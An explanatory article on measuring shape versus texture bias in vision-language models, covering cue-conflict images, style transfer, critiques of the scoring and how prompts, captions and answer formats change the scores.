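# Shape and texture bias in vision-language models: tests with conflicting images and steering by prompt

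## Background: conflicting images and models that answer in words

A cue-conflict image shows the shape of one class of object with the texture of another. Researchers use such images to test whether people and computer models rely more on shape or texture when they name an object. For example, one image has the outline of an elephant filled with texture from a photograph of many bottles, and both "elephant" and "bottle" count as correct. A person will almost always answer "elephant". An image classifier, a network that assigns one label from a fixed list, will more often return "bottle" if it was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a written question and answer in text, have usually chosen the shape more often than these classifiers but less often than people, and their answers can depend on how the question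 is worded.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave the same 1,280 images to ten people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard kind of image classifier. The set covers sixteen everyday classes, from airplane to truck, with five images for every pairing of a shape class with a texture class. A style-transfer algorithm, which repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another, produced them. By shape the team meant all the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside its outline. By texture they meant a pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region, which is how a crowd of bottles can serve as one. (Each bottle in the crowd still has an outline of its own, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) documents this kind of leak from shape into texture.)

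Each participant saw an image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of sixteen icons. The researchers gave neutral instructions, asking for the category that the participant saw and adding that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, they mapped ImageNet's 1,000 labels onto the same sixteen classes. They excluded images whose shape and texture belonged to the same class and counted only answers that matched one or the other. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these decisions. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it in 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet). Given a cat with the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50 labeled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence, and none of its three most probable labels was a kind of cat.

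The result conflicted with a common account of CNNs, in which successive layers assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. It was a problem for neuroscientists who used these networks as models of human object recognition. The result also mattered for robustness, because a ResNet-50 that the same team trained on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings chose shape over texture 81% of the time and was more accurate on images with noise and most other distortions.

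### The parts of a vision-language model

A VLM can take questions because it contains a language model, whereas ResNet-50 takes only pixels and returns a label. Some papers use the term VLM more broadly. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, includes systems that only match images with texts. For tests with prompts, the relevant sense is the narrower one, in which a language model has to produce the answer.

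*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) described LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. It has a simple design, with a vision encoder, a connector and a language model.

The vision encoder is a network that turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It divides the image into a grid of small patches and computes one vector for each patch, taking the rest of the image into account. In LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA, the grid has 24 rows and 24 columns, so an image becomes 576 vectors, as *Imp* (2024) explains.

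These vectors are of no use to a language model as they stand. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector of its own (an embedding), and the encoder's vectors have a different length and a different meaning. The connector translates. In the first LLaVA it is a single matrix W that training adjusts:

H = W · Z

Here Z is the set of vectors from the encoder, and H is the set of translated vectors, which have the same length as word embeddings. For LLaVA-1.5, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and reported better results. Liu and colleagues mention two models with more elaborate connectors: Flamingo, which feeds image information into the language model through extra attention layers, and BLIP-2, which uses a module called a Q-Former.

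The language model then receives one sequence that contains both the translated image vectors and the embeddings of the words in the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the design of the newer Qwen2.5-VL, notes that the image vectors simply enter the context like the embedding of any other token (a token is a word or piece of a word). From this sequence the language model produces its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

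p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × …

The encoder does not pass a class name to the language model. For a cue-conflict image such as the bottle-textured elephant, the language model receives several hundred vectors that may contain evidence for either class, and it has to turn them into a word. In LLaVA, the encoder also never receives the question. Its output Z depends only on the image, so the vectors are identical whether the user asks about shape or texture, and any effect of the wording must arise after the encoder.

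Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the connector, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, and then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions with answers. The encoder's weights stayed frozen in both stages, so the encoder inside LLaVA is the same network that anyone can download and test by itself. Researchers can therefore compare the VLM with its own encoder on the same images.

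Recent models keep the three parts but make that comparison harder to interpret. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder (SigLIP-2), a two-layer connector and a Qwen3 language model. The developers trained only the connector in the first stage, then trained all three parts together, on about a trillion tokens in the next stage alone. They also send vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The encoder in Qwen3-VL is no longer the published SigLIP-2, so a difference between Qwen3-VL and SigLIP-2 could come from changes in the encoder as well as from the language model.

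### CLIP and zero-shot classification

LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. Both encoders map their input into one shared space, where an image and a text can be compared directly. A training batch of N image-text pairs gives N × N possible combinations, of which N are real pairs and N² − N are wrong. Training raised the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of the real pairs and lowered it for the wrong ones. N was 32,768, so each image was compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones.

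CLIP's training uses no fixed list of classes, but the trained model can still classify images. To label a cue-conflict image, a researcher runs the names of the sixteen classes through the text encoder and the image through the image encoder. CLIP's label is the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. Radford and colleagues called this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the dataset it is tested on. On ImageNet, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

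The wording of the class name has some effect on accuracy. A single word can be ambiguous ("crane" is a bird and a machine), and images on the internet seldom have one-word captions. Radford and colleagues therefore placed each name in a template, "A photo of a {label}.", which raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%. This kind of prompting is limited, because it changes the text vectors that represent the classes but not the image vector.

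Zero-shot classification lets researchers score a VLM's encoder by itself. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) used it this way in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, the first large study of shape and texture bias in VLMs. They compared eleven VLMs with their encoders. Eight of the VLMs contained the same version of CLIP (ViT-L/14, at a resolution of 336 pixels), and the other three contained encoders from EVA-CLIP, a later family with the same kind of training. The zero-shot score depends on how the encoder's output is used as well as on the encoder itself. Zero-shot classification condenses the image into one vector and applies a fixed rule, whereas the language model in LLaVA receives the whole grid of patch vectors and has learned its own way of using them. Zero-shot classification is still the natural baseline, since CLIP's training prepared it for exactly this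 use.

### Shape bias as a number

The percentages for people and for ResNet-50 are values of shape bias. The calculation starts from two simpler quantities. Shape accuracy is the share of all images for which the answer is the shape class, and texture accuracy is the share for which it is the texture class. Gavrikov and colleagues combine them as follows:

cue accuracy = shape accuracy + texture accuracy

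shape bias = shape accuracy ÷ cue accuracy

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* writes the second formula in counts, as the number of correct shape decisions divided by the number of correct decisions of either kind. The result is the same because the total number of images cancels out.

Suppose a model labels 100 cue-conflict images. It gives the shape class for 45 of them, the texture class for 30, and a third class for the other 25 (for example, it calls a bottle-textured elephant a truck). Its shape accuracy is 45%, its texture accuracy is 30%, and its cue accuracy is 75%. Its shape bias is 45 ÷ 75, or 60%.

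Suppose that a change to the model halves the texture answers to 15 and leaves the shape answers at 45. Shape bias rises to 45 ÷ 60, or 75%, although the model names no more shapes correctly than before. Only the fall in cue accuracy, from 75% to 60%, shows that the model has lost correct texture answers. Gavrikov and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every image that it would otherwise have classified by texture. Shape bias is therefore hard to interpret without cue accuracy.

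Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match one of the two cues, so it can leave out many images. In the tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.3% and a cue accuracy of 67.33%. The network therefore gave the shape class for about 15% of all images, the texture class for about 52%, and neither for roughly a third. The human shape bias of 95.9% also covers only the answers that matched one of the cues. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard to recognise for both people and networks.

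A shape bias of 50% can come from a model that recognises both cues well and follows each half the time, or from blind guessing. With sixteen options, a guesser would pick the shape class and the texture class equally often, one time in sixteen each. Cue accuracy distinguishes the two cases, since the guesser's would be only 12.5%.

### What the language model adds

A classifier's shape-bias score describes a single trained network. A VLM joins two networks that were trained separately, so it may or may not keep its encoder's preference. Gavrikov and colleagues consider the possibility that the language model learns to use the encoder as a classifier and passes on the result, in which case the VLM's shape bias would equal the encoder's. Alternatively, the encoder's vectors may carry evidence for both the elephant and the bottle, which the connector and the language model then weigh in their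 own way.

Comparing a VLM with ResNet-50 alone cannot show what the language model contributes, because the VLM's image encoder may already have a stronger shape bias than ResNet-50. CLIP ViT-L/14, for example, has a shape bias of about 60% in zero-shot classification, before a language model is added. A VLM that used this encoder and scored 62% would be far above ResNet-50 but only slightly above its own encoder.

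The other question is whether words can change the preference. Gavrikov and colleagues used a neutral prompt, which names neither cue ("Which option best describes the image?"), and biased prompts, which ask for one of them ("Identify the primary shape in the image."). The difference in shape bias between these prompts measures steerability, or how far a user can shift the preference at run time without retraining the model. The only comparable way to shift a CNN's preference was to change its training data. To raise ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, Geirhos and colleagues had to restyle every image in ImageNet and retrain the network. If a prompt could produce even part of that change, the preference would depend partly on what the user asks for, and a single shape-bias score would describe a model only under the prompt used to measure it.

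## How the conflict images are made, and what is wrong with them

A shape-bias score depends on the images as well as the model. If the elephant's outline is too faint to recognise, or if the bottle texture still contains visible bottles, the answer "bottle" is weak evidence of a preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues combined their photographs with an algorithm called style transfer, which affects whether an image has two separate cues of similar strength.

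### Neural style transfer

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, introduced the method to repaint photographs in the style of well-known artworks. They used VGG-19, a CNN already trained to recognise objects, and did not change its weights. Their algorithm changes the pixels of a new image until the network's responses to it partly match its responses to the photograph and partly match its responses to the painting.

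Each layer of a CNN contains a set of filters, and each filter responds to one kind of feature, such as an edge at a certain angle. Let Fᵢⱼ be the response of filter i at position j when the network looks at the new image, and Pᵢⱼ the same response for the photograph. The content loss is the squared difference between the two:

content loss = ½ Σᵢⱼ (Fᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)²

This loss is small only when the same features appear in the same places, so minimising it preserves the layout of the photograph. Gatys and colleagues computed it in one of the higher layers, where the responses capture objects and their arrangement but do not determine the exact pixel values.

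For style they needed a measure that ignores where things are. They used the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of filters responds together:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ · Fⱼₖ

Each entry multiplies the responses of filters i and j at a position k and adds up the products over all positions. A photograph of green bottles would give a high value for a filter that responds to green and one that responds to vertical edges. Because the formula sums over positions, shuffling the positions would leave the matrix unchanged. The style loss in one layer compares the Gram matrix G of the new image with the Gram matrix A of the painting, where N is the number of filters and M the number of positions:

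style loss in one layer = 1/(4N²M²) · Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)²

Gatys and colleagues averaged this loss over five layers, from the lowest part of the network to the highest, and then combined the two losses:

total loss = α · content loss + β · style loss

The algorithm starts from random noise. It calculates how to change each pixel to reduce the total loss, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. For a cue-conflict image, for example, a photograph of a cat supplies the content and a close-up of elephant skin supplies the style.

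These formulas are not specific to texture as people understand it. The Gram matrix also captures colour. More importantly, a single "position" in a high layer covers a large patch of the image, so a filter there can respond to the neck of a bottle or to an eye. The Gram matrix records that such a part occurs but not where. Gatys and colleagues found that the structures copied from the painting became larger and more complex as they added higher layers to the style loss.

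They also wrote that content and style cannot be completely separated. Usually no image satisfies both losses, so the result is a compromise set by the ratio of α to β. A strong emphasis on style made the photograph almost disappear, while a strong emphasis on content kept it clear but matched the style less well.

### From 208 photographs to 1,200 conflicts

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of the sixteen classes, and 48 photographs of textures, three for each class. For animals, the textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, which make up eleven of the sixteen classes, the team mostly used crowds of the object, like the many bottles that fill the elephant. They kept a photograph only if all four of their CNNs classified it correctly, since a texture that a network cannot recognise by itself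 is useless in a conflict. They applied this check to the source photographs, then drew pairs at random and combined them automatically with style transfer.

The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations. The team made only 1,280, so that one person could see them all in a 47-minute session. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same class (such as a bicycle with bicycle texture), which leaves 1,200 images with a conflict. Each texture photograph appears in 25 of the 1,200 on average, so a poor one affects about 2% of the test.

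The same researchers had also tested silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain shape and almost no texture, and CNNs recognised these much less well than people did. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so their low scores might only have reflected a lack of such images in training. Style transfer was a practical choice because it produces images that look more like photographs, which avoids part of this problem.

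### Leaking and unequal cues

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* criticises the set in detail and proposes a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. The researchers first tested whether the shape and texture cues are separate. For many ImageNet-trained models, they compared how well each class was recognised from the cues in the conflict images and from plain silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer kept the cues apart, shape accuracy should correlate with accuracy on both kinds of drawing, and texture accuracy with neither. Instead, shape accuracy correlated with accuracy on the edge drawings but not the silhouettes, and texture accuracy also correlated somewhat with accuracy on the drawings. This suggests that the images preserve local contours better than overall form, and that the texture cue carries some shape information. The evidence is indirect, because some classes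 may be easy to recognise in any form. The team's example images are more direct evidence, since the outlines of objects from the texture photograph are still visible.

The cues also differ in strength. In an image of a keyboard with elephant texture, the keyboard is unrecognisable. In another image, a clock texture hides the shape of a bear. The ratio of α to β does not solve this, because it controls how closely the image matches two sets of network responses, not how easily anyone can recognise either cue. The same ratio can give a clear shape with one pair of photographs and an invisible one with another.

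To measure how recognisable the cues are, the REFINED-BIAS team ran an online study with 88 participants; 22 saw the older conflict images and 66 saw the new ones. Each participant completed 100 tasks, half on shape and half on texture, choosing from a given list of classes. Those who saw the conflict images had to name both the shape and the texture. The team reported average accuracy and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

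| Images | Cue | Human accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | Shape | 78% | 0.73 |
| Cue-conflict | Texture | 42% | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | Shape | 99% | 0.98 |
| REFINED-BIAS | Texture | 87% | 0.80 |

People who were trying to name the texture of a conflict image thus failed more often than they succeeded. This affects how to interpret the human shape bias of 95.9%, the usual reference point for models. Suppose an observer has no preference and recognises the shape in 78% of images and the texture in 42%, independently of each other. If she names the cue she recognises when there is only one, and chooses between them at random when she recognises both, her shape bias would be about 71%. The human score is well above that, so people do seem to prefer shape, but part of its distance from 50% may come from textures they could not identify.

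The two sets are less directly comparable than they appear in the table. REFINED-BIAS shows one cue at a time, with no competing cue. The researchers also chose its twenty classes for a distinctive shape (hourglass, iPod) or a distinctive texture (strawberry, brain coral), whereas the metal surface of a car or boat in the older set was never likely to identify it. The 22 participants were a convenience sample of members of the researchers' lab and their acquaintances. But the low figure for texture does not depend on the comparison with the new set.

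### Problems with the scoring

REFINED-BIAS also criticises the ratio, because a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias (80%) as one that names them in 80% and 20%. It reports a practical case in which ResNet classifiers were compressed by storing their numbers with fewer bits, from 32 down to 2. Accuracy on ImageNet fell, but shape bias on the conflict images rose. On the new images, the networks became worse at recognising both shape and texture, so their higher shape bias did not reflect better shape recognition.

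Their other objection is to restricting the permitted answers. If a classifier ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for an image, but the test permits only "cat" and "dog", the recorded answer is "cat". Counting this as successful recognition overstates how well the model identified the image. Across the CNNs the team tested, restricting the list raised average shape accuracy on the conflict images from 4% to 20% and texture accuracy from 21% to 30%. The effect on the shape-bias ratio can be much smaller. For ResNet-50, the ratio was a little under 20% with the full list and 22% with the restricted one.

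REFINED-BIAS replaces both parts of the test. It contains 6,000 images, 300 for each class. The shape images show white contours on a black background, and the texture images consist of small patches that the team cut from inside an object and rearranged. For scoring, the researchers rank all of a model's labels from most to least probable and look up the rank r of the correct one:

shape sensitivity = average of 1/r over the shape images

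texture sensitivity = average of 1/r over the texture images

A correct label counts as 1 in first place, 1/2 in second place and 1/100 in hundredth place. Accuracy would count the last two as 0. If the correct labels for three shape images rank first, second and fourth, shape sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) ÷ 3, or about 0.58. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities. This ratio has the same form as the earlier one, but the two sensitivities are reported with it. By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 is almost equally sensitive to shape (0.563) and texture (0.568), whereas its shape bias on the conflict images is 22%.

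To argue that the new test is more reliable, the team compared ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. They expected training on restyled images to raise shape bias and adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to tiny changes in its input, not to change it. The results on REFINED-BIAS matched both expectations. On the conflict images, training on restyled images had no statistically significant effect, while adversarial training strongly raised shape bias.

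This argument depends on the expectations being correct. If adversarial training does make networks rely more on shape, the older test's result for it was correct. The result for restyling is also weaker than it looks, because that group contained only three networks. With the restricted answer list, their shape biases on the conflict images were 23%, 31% and 37%, all above the baseline's 22%. A significance test on three values can easily miss a real difference. Geirhos and colleagues had found a far larger increase in the network they trained on restyled images alone.

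Another reason to keep the two tests separate is that REFINED-BIAS measures only how well a model can use each cue when the other is absent. A model that recognises both cues well might still consistently follow one of them when they conflict in the same image.

### Texture outside the object

Style transfer repaints the entire picture, including the white background around the object. In an image of a cat with elephant skin, the skin therefore continues past the cat to the edges of the frame. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by using conflict images with the texture masked out of the background. The object keeps the same shape, so a score that measured the quality of shape recognition should barely change.

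Instead, shape-bias scores, adjusted for how accurately each model recognises shapes, rose consistently and substantially across 86 models. Masking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled pictures raises scores on the standard images. The background evidently contributes to the texture answers in the standard test. Masking may also make the shape itself easier to recognise, since an outline is easier to see against a blank background than against more of the same pattern. In either case, the same model's score depends on how much of the image the texture fills.

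Doshi and colleagues proposed a measure that tests shape without setting it against texture. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair built from the same sixteen square pieces. One picture might show a wolf and the other an elephant, for example, and the animals can be told apart only by the arrangement of the pieces. A model receives credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine classes, this would happen by chance in about 1 of 81 pairs.

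Training on restyled images, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this new score. Across all 86 models, the two measures were moderately correlated (r = 0.64). Networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet could also have very different scores on the new measure. A vision transformer trained only on labelled images solved 24% of the pairs, while a SigLIP encoder of the same size, trained on images with text, solved 78%. SigLIP is the predecessor of the encoder in Qwen3-VL. A model can therefore have a high shape-bias score because it is poor at texture, even if it can't reliably recognise a whole object from the arrangement of its parts.

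### Which flaws matter for a vision-language model

Gavrikov and colleagues have a more favourable view of the images. They looked at the answers of 19 VLMs to the 1,200 conflict images. Every model missed both cues on only 6 images, and every model named one of the two cues on 320. The researchers took the low number of complete misses as a good sign of the dataset's quality. They also found those six images still recognisable, though they admitted that knowing the right answers may have influenced them.

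The figure of 6 is weaker evidence than it seems, because one lucky guess among the 19 models is enough to keep an image off the list of failures. If all 19 guessed independently, each with the guesser's cue accuracy of 12.5%, they would all miss both cues on only about 8% of the images, or 95 out of 1,200. The 320 images on which every model succeeded are better evidence, since guessing could not produce them. But both counts accept either cue as correct, so the bear that disappears behind a clock texture would count as a success if the models answered "clock". The agreement among VLMs therefore shows that most images contain at least one recognisable cue, while *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* argues that many do not contain two.

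The scoring problems are easier to handle for VLMs than for the older classifiers. Gavrikov and colleagues report shape bias together with cue accuracy, which ranged from 59.5% to 90.8% in their multiple-choice test. The objection to restricted answers also changes, because the prompt asks a VLM to choose among the sixteen options and nobody filters a longer list of predictions afterwards. The options still force an answer that the model might not have given otherwise. When the researchers asked for short descriptions instead, 11.4% to 60.4% of the descriptions mentioned none of the sixteen classes, depending on the model.

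The flaws in the images themselves are more serious, because no change to the question or the formula removes them. Leaking shape is a particular problem when a prompt names a cue. A VLM asked for the primary shape in the bottle-filled elephant could reasonably answer "bottle", since the picture contains dozens of bottle shapes, but the test would record this as a texture answer. Eleven of the classes are manufactured objects, so this could affect a large part of the set. Unequal cue strength also limits steering. If a texture is unrecognisable, a prompt that asks for it cannot produce the right answer, however well the model follows instructions.

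These defects matter less when researchers compare a VLM with its own encoder, or one prompt with another, because both sides of the comparison use the same images. Any difference must come from the model, the wording or the way the answer is read out. The absolute numbers are less reliable. A shape bias of 60% might have been noticeably higher with a blank background, so its distance from 50% or from the human 96% depends on the images as well as the model.

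## From a model's answer to a shape-bias score

ResNet-50 gives a probability for every class on its list, and the most probable class is its answer. A VLM answers in text, so researchers need a rule for counting each answer as shape, texture or neither. For the bottle-textured elephant, a VLM might write "L", "elephant", "an elephant made of bottles" or a refusal. Gavrikov and colleagues used multiple choice and captioning to test 23 VLMs, most of them from 2023 and early 2024. They started a new conversation for each image, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

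### Multiple choice

The multiple-choice prompt starts with the neutral question "Which option best describes the image?". It then lists the sixteen classes in alphabetical order, from "A. airplane" to "P. truck", and ends with an instruction to answer with only the letter. For the bottle-textured elephant, L (elephant) is the shape answer and F (bottle) is the texture answer. The other fourteen letters count as neither. The list has no "none of these" option.

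Many answers did not follow the requested format. Some gave the letter and the label ("H. cat."), some only the label, and some a whole sentence about the image. Punctuation and capitals also varied ("H", "h)"). The researchers corrected the first two kinds automatically, using the letter if it disagreed with the label. They could also recover longer explanations that included the option's letter. They deliberately avoided heavier processing and counted all other answers as wrong. For most models, these were a negligible share of answers.

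Qwen-VL Chat, CogAgent, CogVLM and UForm-Gen followed the instructions so poorly that they received no multiple-choice score. The multiple-choice results therefore leave out the two models that relied most on texture in the captioning task, Qwen-VL Chat and UForm-Gen, which had the lowest shape biases of all 23 models (38.2% and 38.8%).

The fixed order of the options could also matter, since a model may favour certain letters regardless of the image. Each class supplies the shape in 75 of the 1,200 conflict images and the texture in another 75, so a model that always answered "A" would score the same as blind guessing. A preference for particular letters would therefore move a model's score towards 50%, and would not by itself create a preference for shape or texture.

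### Captions

The captioning task used the prompt "Describe the image. Keep your response short." The prompt did not list the classes, so the model's description could focus on any aspect of the image. The researchers then matched each description to one of the sixteen classes in two ways.

The first method, which produced the score, used an embedding model called ember-v1 to turn the description and the sixteen class names into vectors. The class whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the description's vector became the vision-language model's answer. This is zero-shot classification again, but with a caption in place of the image. The method always returns a class, even for a caption such as "a black and white abstract pattern".

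The second method was a check on the first. The team asked another language model, a version of Mixtral, to list every class that each caption mentioned, or to reply "X" if there were none. This shows which captions mentioned no class and which mentioned two. "An elephant made of bottles", for example, mentions both cues, but the embedding method records only one. Captions that mentioned both were fairly rare. On average, 92.2% of a model's captions mentioned at most one class, and the lowest figure for any model was 79.3%.

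Captions that mentioned no class were much more common, at 31.9% on average. This figure may be somewhat too high. When the language model found no class in a caption, the embedding model still matched the caption to one of the two cues more often than chance, which suggests to Gavrikov and colleagues that the language model had overlooked some objects. Some of these captions may instead have hinted at a class without naming it, as "grey wrinkled skin" hints at an elephant.

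### Turning scores back into counts

A model's shape bias and cue accuracy are together enough to recover the approximate number of answers of each kind. InternVL-Chat 1.1, an open model with an unusually large vision encoder, had a shape bias of 68.3% and a cue accuracy of 89.33% in the multiple-choice task:

answers that match a cue = 0.8933 × 1,200 ≈ 1,072

shape answers = 0.683 × 1,072 ≈ 732

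texture answers = 1,072 − 732 = 340

neither = 1,200 − 1,072 = 128

The model named the shape in 61% of all images and the texture in 28%. The same calculation for two other models, Qwen-VL Max and MoE-LLaVA-Qwen, shows why the counts are useful. Qwen-VL Max is a commercial model from Alibaba. MoE-LLaVA-Qwen is a variant of LLaVA-1.5 with a smaller language model that uses only some of its parts for each token.

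| Model | Shape bias | Cue accuracy | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.33% | 732 | 340 | 128 |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4% | 85.50% | 640 | 386 | 174 |
| MoE-LLaVA-Qwen | 62.9% | 59.50% | 449 | 265 | 486 |

Qwen-VL Max and MoE-LLaVA-Qwen have almost the same shape bias, but Qwen-VL Max named the shape in 191 more images and the texture in 121 more. MoE-LLaVA-Qwen missed both cues in about 40% of the images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* describes the same problem with invented numbers.

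Low cue accuracy can result from difficulty with the answer format as well as from poor vision. In the captioning task, MoE-LLaVA-Qwen's cue accuracy was 75.33%, higher than Qwen-VL Max's 68.50%, and its shape bias hardly changed (63.2%). At least some of its multiple-choice errors must therefore come from difficulty with the format, such as matching the image to the right letter.

The counts also give a rough idea of how precise a score is. If b is the shape bias and n is the number of answers that match a cue, the standard error is:

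standard error = √(b × (1 − b) ÷ n)

The standard error for InternVL-Chat 1.1 is about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±2.8 points. For MoE-LLaVA-Qwen, with only 714 usable answers, the interval is about ±3.5 points. The formula treats the images as independent, but many share a source photograph, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A difference of one or two points between models is therefore little evidence that their shape bias differs.

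### Refusals and generic captions

GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model with vision, had the lowest shape bias in the multiple-choice task (47.9%) and a cue accuracy of only 69.75%. Its accuracy was low partly because it refused to answer in 131 of 1,280 conversations, or about 10%. Every other model refused less than 1% of the time. If GPT-4V refused at the same rate on the 1,200 conflict images, it refused about 123 times, which would be a third of the images on which it named neither cue.

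The formula counts only shape and texture answers, so refusals do not affect the measured shape bias, as Gavrikov and colleagues note. But the score could be misleading if the model tended to refuse a particular kind of image. GPT-4V gave about 401 shape answers and 436 texture answers, and refused 123 images. Its shape bias would have been about 55% if it had chosen the shape in all the refused images, and about 42% if it had chosen the texture in all of them. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range extends far enough on either side of 50% that the refusals make it unclear which cue GPT-4V preferred.

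Generic captions affect the score more directly, because the embedding method assigns a class to them anyway. The language model found no class in 60.4% of GPT-4V's captions, the highest share in the study. With all captions included, GPT-4V had a shape bias of 53.6% and a cue accuracy of 52.67%. Without the generic ones, its shape bias rose to 62.9% and its cue accuracy to 93.14%.

The size of this change suggests that, of about 725 generic captions, the embedding model matched roughly 60 to the shape and 129 to the texture. Their shape bias was therefore only about 32%, compared with 62.9% for the captions that named a class. Much of GPT-4V's apparent preference for texture in this task thus came from captions that did not clearly name anything. A plausible explanation is that vague captions often describe surface patterns and colours, and so end up closer to the texture class.

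Dropping generic captions raised the shape bias of 22 of the 23 models, usually by a few points. The researchers still kept all captions in their main results, partly because dropping them removes a lot of data. It also leaves each model with a different set of images, which makes the models hard to compare. GPT-4V's 62.9% is based on only about 40% of the images, and these may well be the ones with the clearest objects. It is best to report shape bias both with and without generic captions, along with the share of generic captions, since neither figure is the single correct one.

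### How much the protocol matters

The researchers tested several neutral prompts on LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, in the multiple-choice task:

| Prompt | Shape bias | Cue accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default question | 59.2% | 82.58% |
| Default question, options written as "a photo of a {class}" | 59.5% | 81.92% |
| Request to describe the object | 60.2% | 81.33% |
| Request to describe the object, with the same longer options | 59.4% | 80.17% |
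| No question, only the options | 59.5% | 81.33% |

The full range is one percentage point, well within the uncertainty of a single score. Even removing the question made almost no difference, presumably because a list of objects next to an image makes the task obvious. Ordinary variation in wording therefore can't explain a ten-point shift in the experiments with biased prompts. This result comes from only one model, however, and all five prompts listed the classes in the same order.

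Captions were more sensitive to the prompt's wording. Removing the request to keep the response short barely changed LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias (from 64.0% to 63.6%) but raised the share of generic captions from 39.5% to 46.8%. Replacing the request with "Be precise." raised the shape bias to 67.3% and the share of generic captions to 50.6%. It is unclear how much of the increase in shape bias reflects a stronger preference for shape, because the prompt also changed how many captions named a class.

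The team also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. A language model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

A higher temperature T makes the probabilities more equal. If a model's odds of choosing "L" over "F" are 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they fall to 3 to 1 at a temperature of 2, and the model chooses "F" noticeably more often. If the odds start at 999 to 1, they fall only to about 32 to 1, and the answer rarely changes. LLaVA-NeXT 7B usually gives one letter a very high probability, which helps explain why temperature had no clear effect on its shape bias in the multiple-choice task. Temperature had no clear effect on shape bias in the captioning task either. High temperatures reduced cue accuracy, but they affected shape and texture answers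 about equally. The researchers therefore considered it fair to run the other models at their default settings.

Finally, they replaced ember-v1 with SFR-Embedding, which at the time led a standard ranking of English embedding models. Cue accuracy rose negligibly and shape bias stayed largely the same, so the choice between these two models evidently matters little. But both always return a class, even for generic captions, so the comparison cannot show whether such captions should be assigned one.

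The choice of task had a larger effect than any of these details, at least for some models. Across the 19 models with scores for both tasks, Gavrikov and colleagues report an average shape bias of 61.6% for multiple choice and 63.9% for captions. Average cue accuracy was 78.9% for multiple choice and 71.0% for captions. Some models' shape bias changed more than the average, in both directions. Thirteen models had a higher shape bias in their captions, five had a lower one and one stayed the same. InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B fell from 73.8% in multiple choice to 67.7% in captions, while LLaVA-NeXT 34B rose from 56.0% to 66.2%. Without its generic captions, LLaVA-NeXT 34B reached 73.6%. Depending on which of these three scores is used, the model can appear to barely prefer shape or to be among the most shape-biased in the study.

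### What a replication should record

A replication with current models should publish the exact prompt and every raw answer, so that other researchers can apply a different scoring rule without rerunning the models. Gavrikov and colleagues published their models' answers for each image. The replication should also report how many of each model's answers were shape, texture, another class, refusals or unreadable, because the two percentages alone do not separate the last three.

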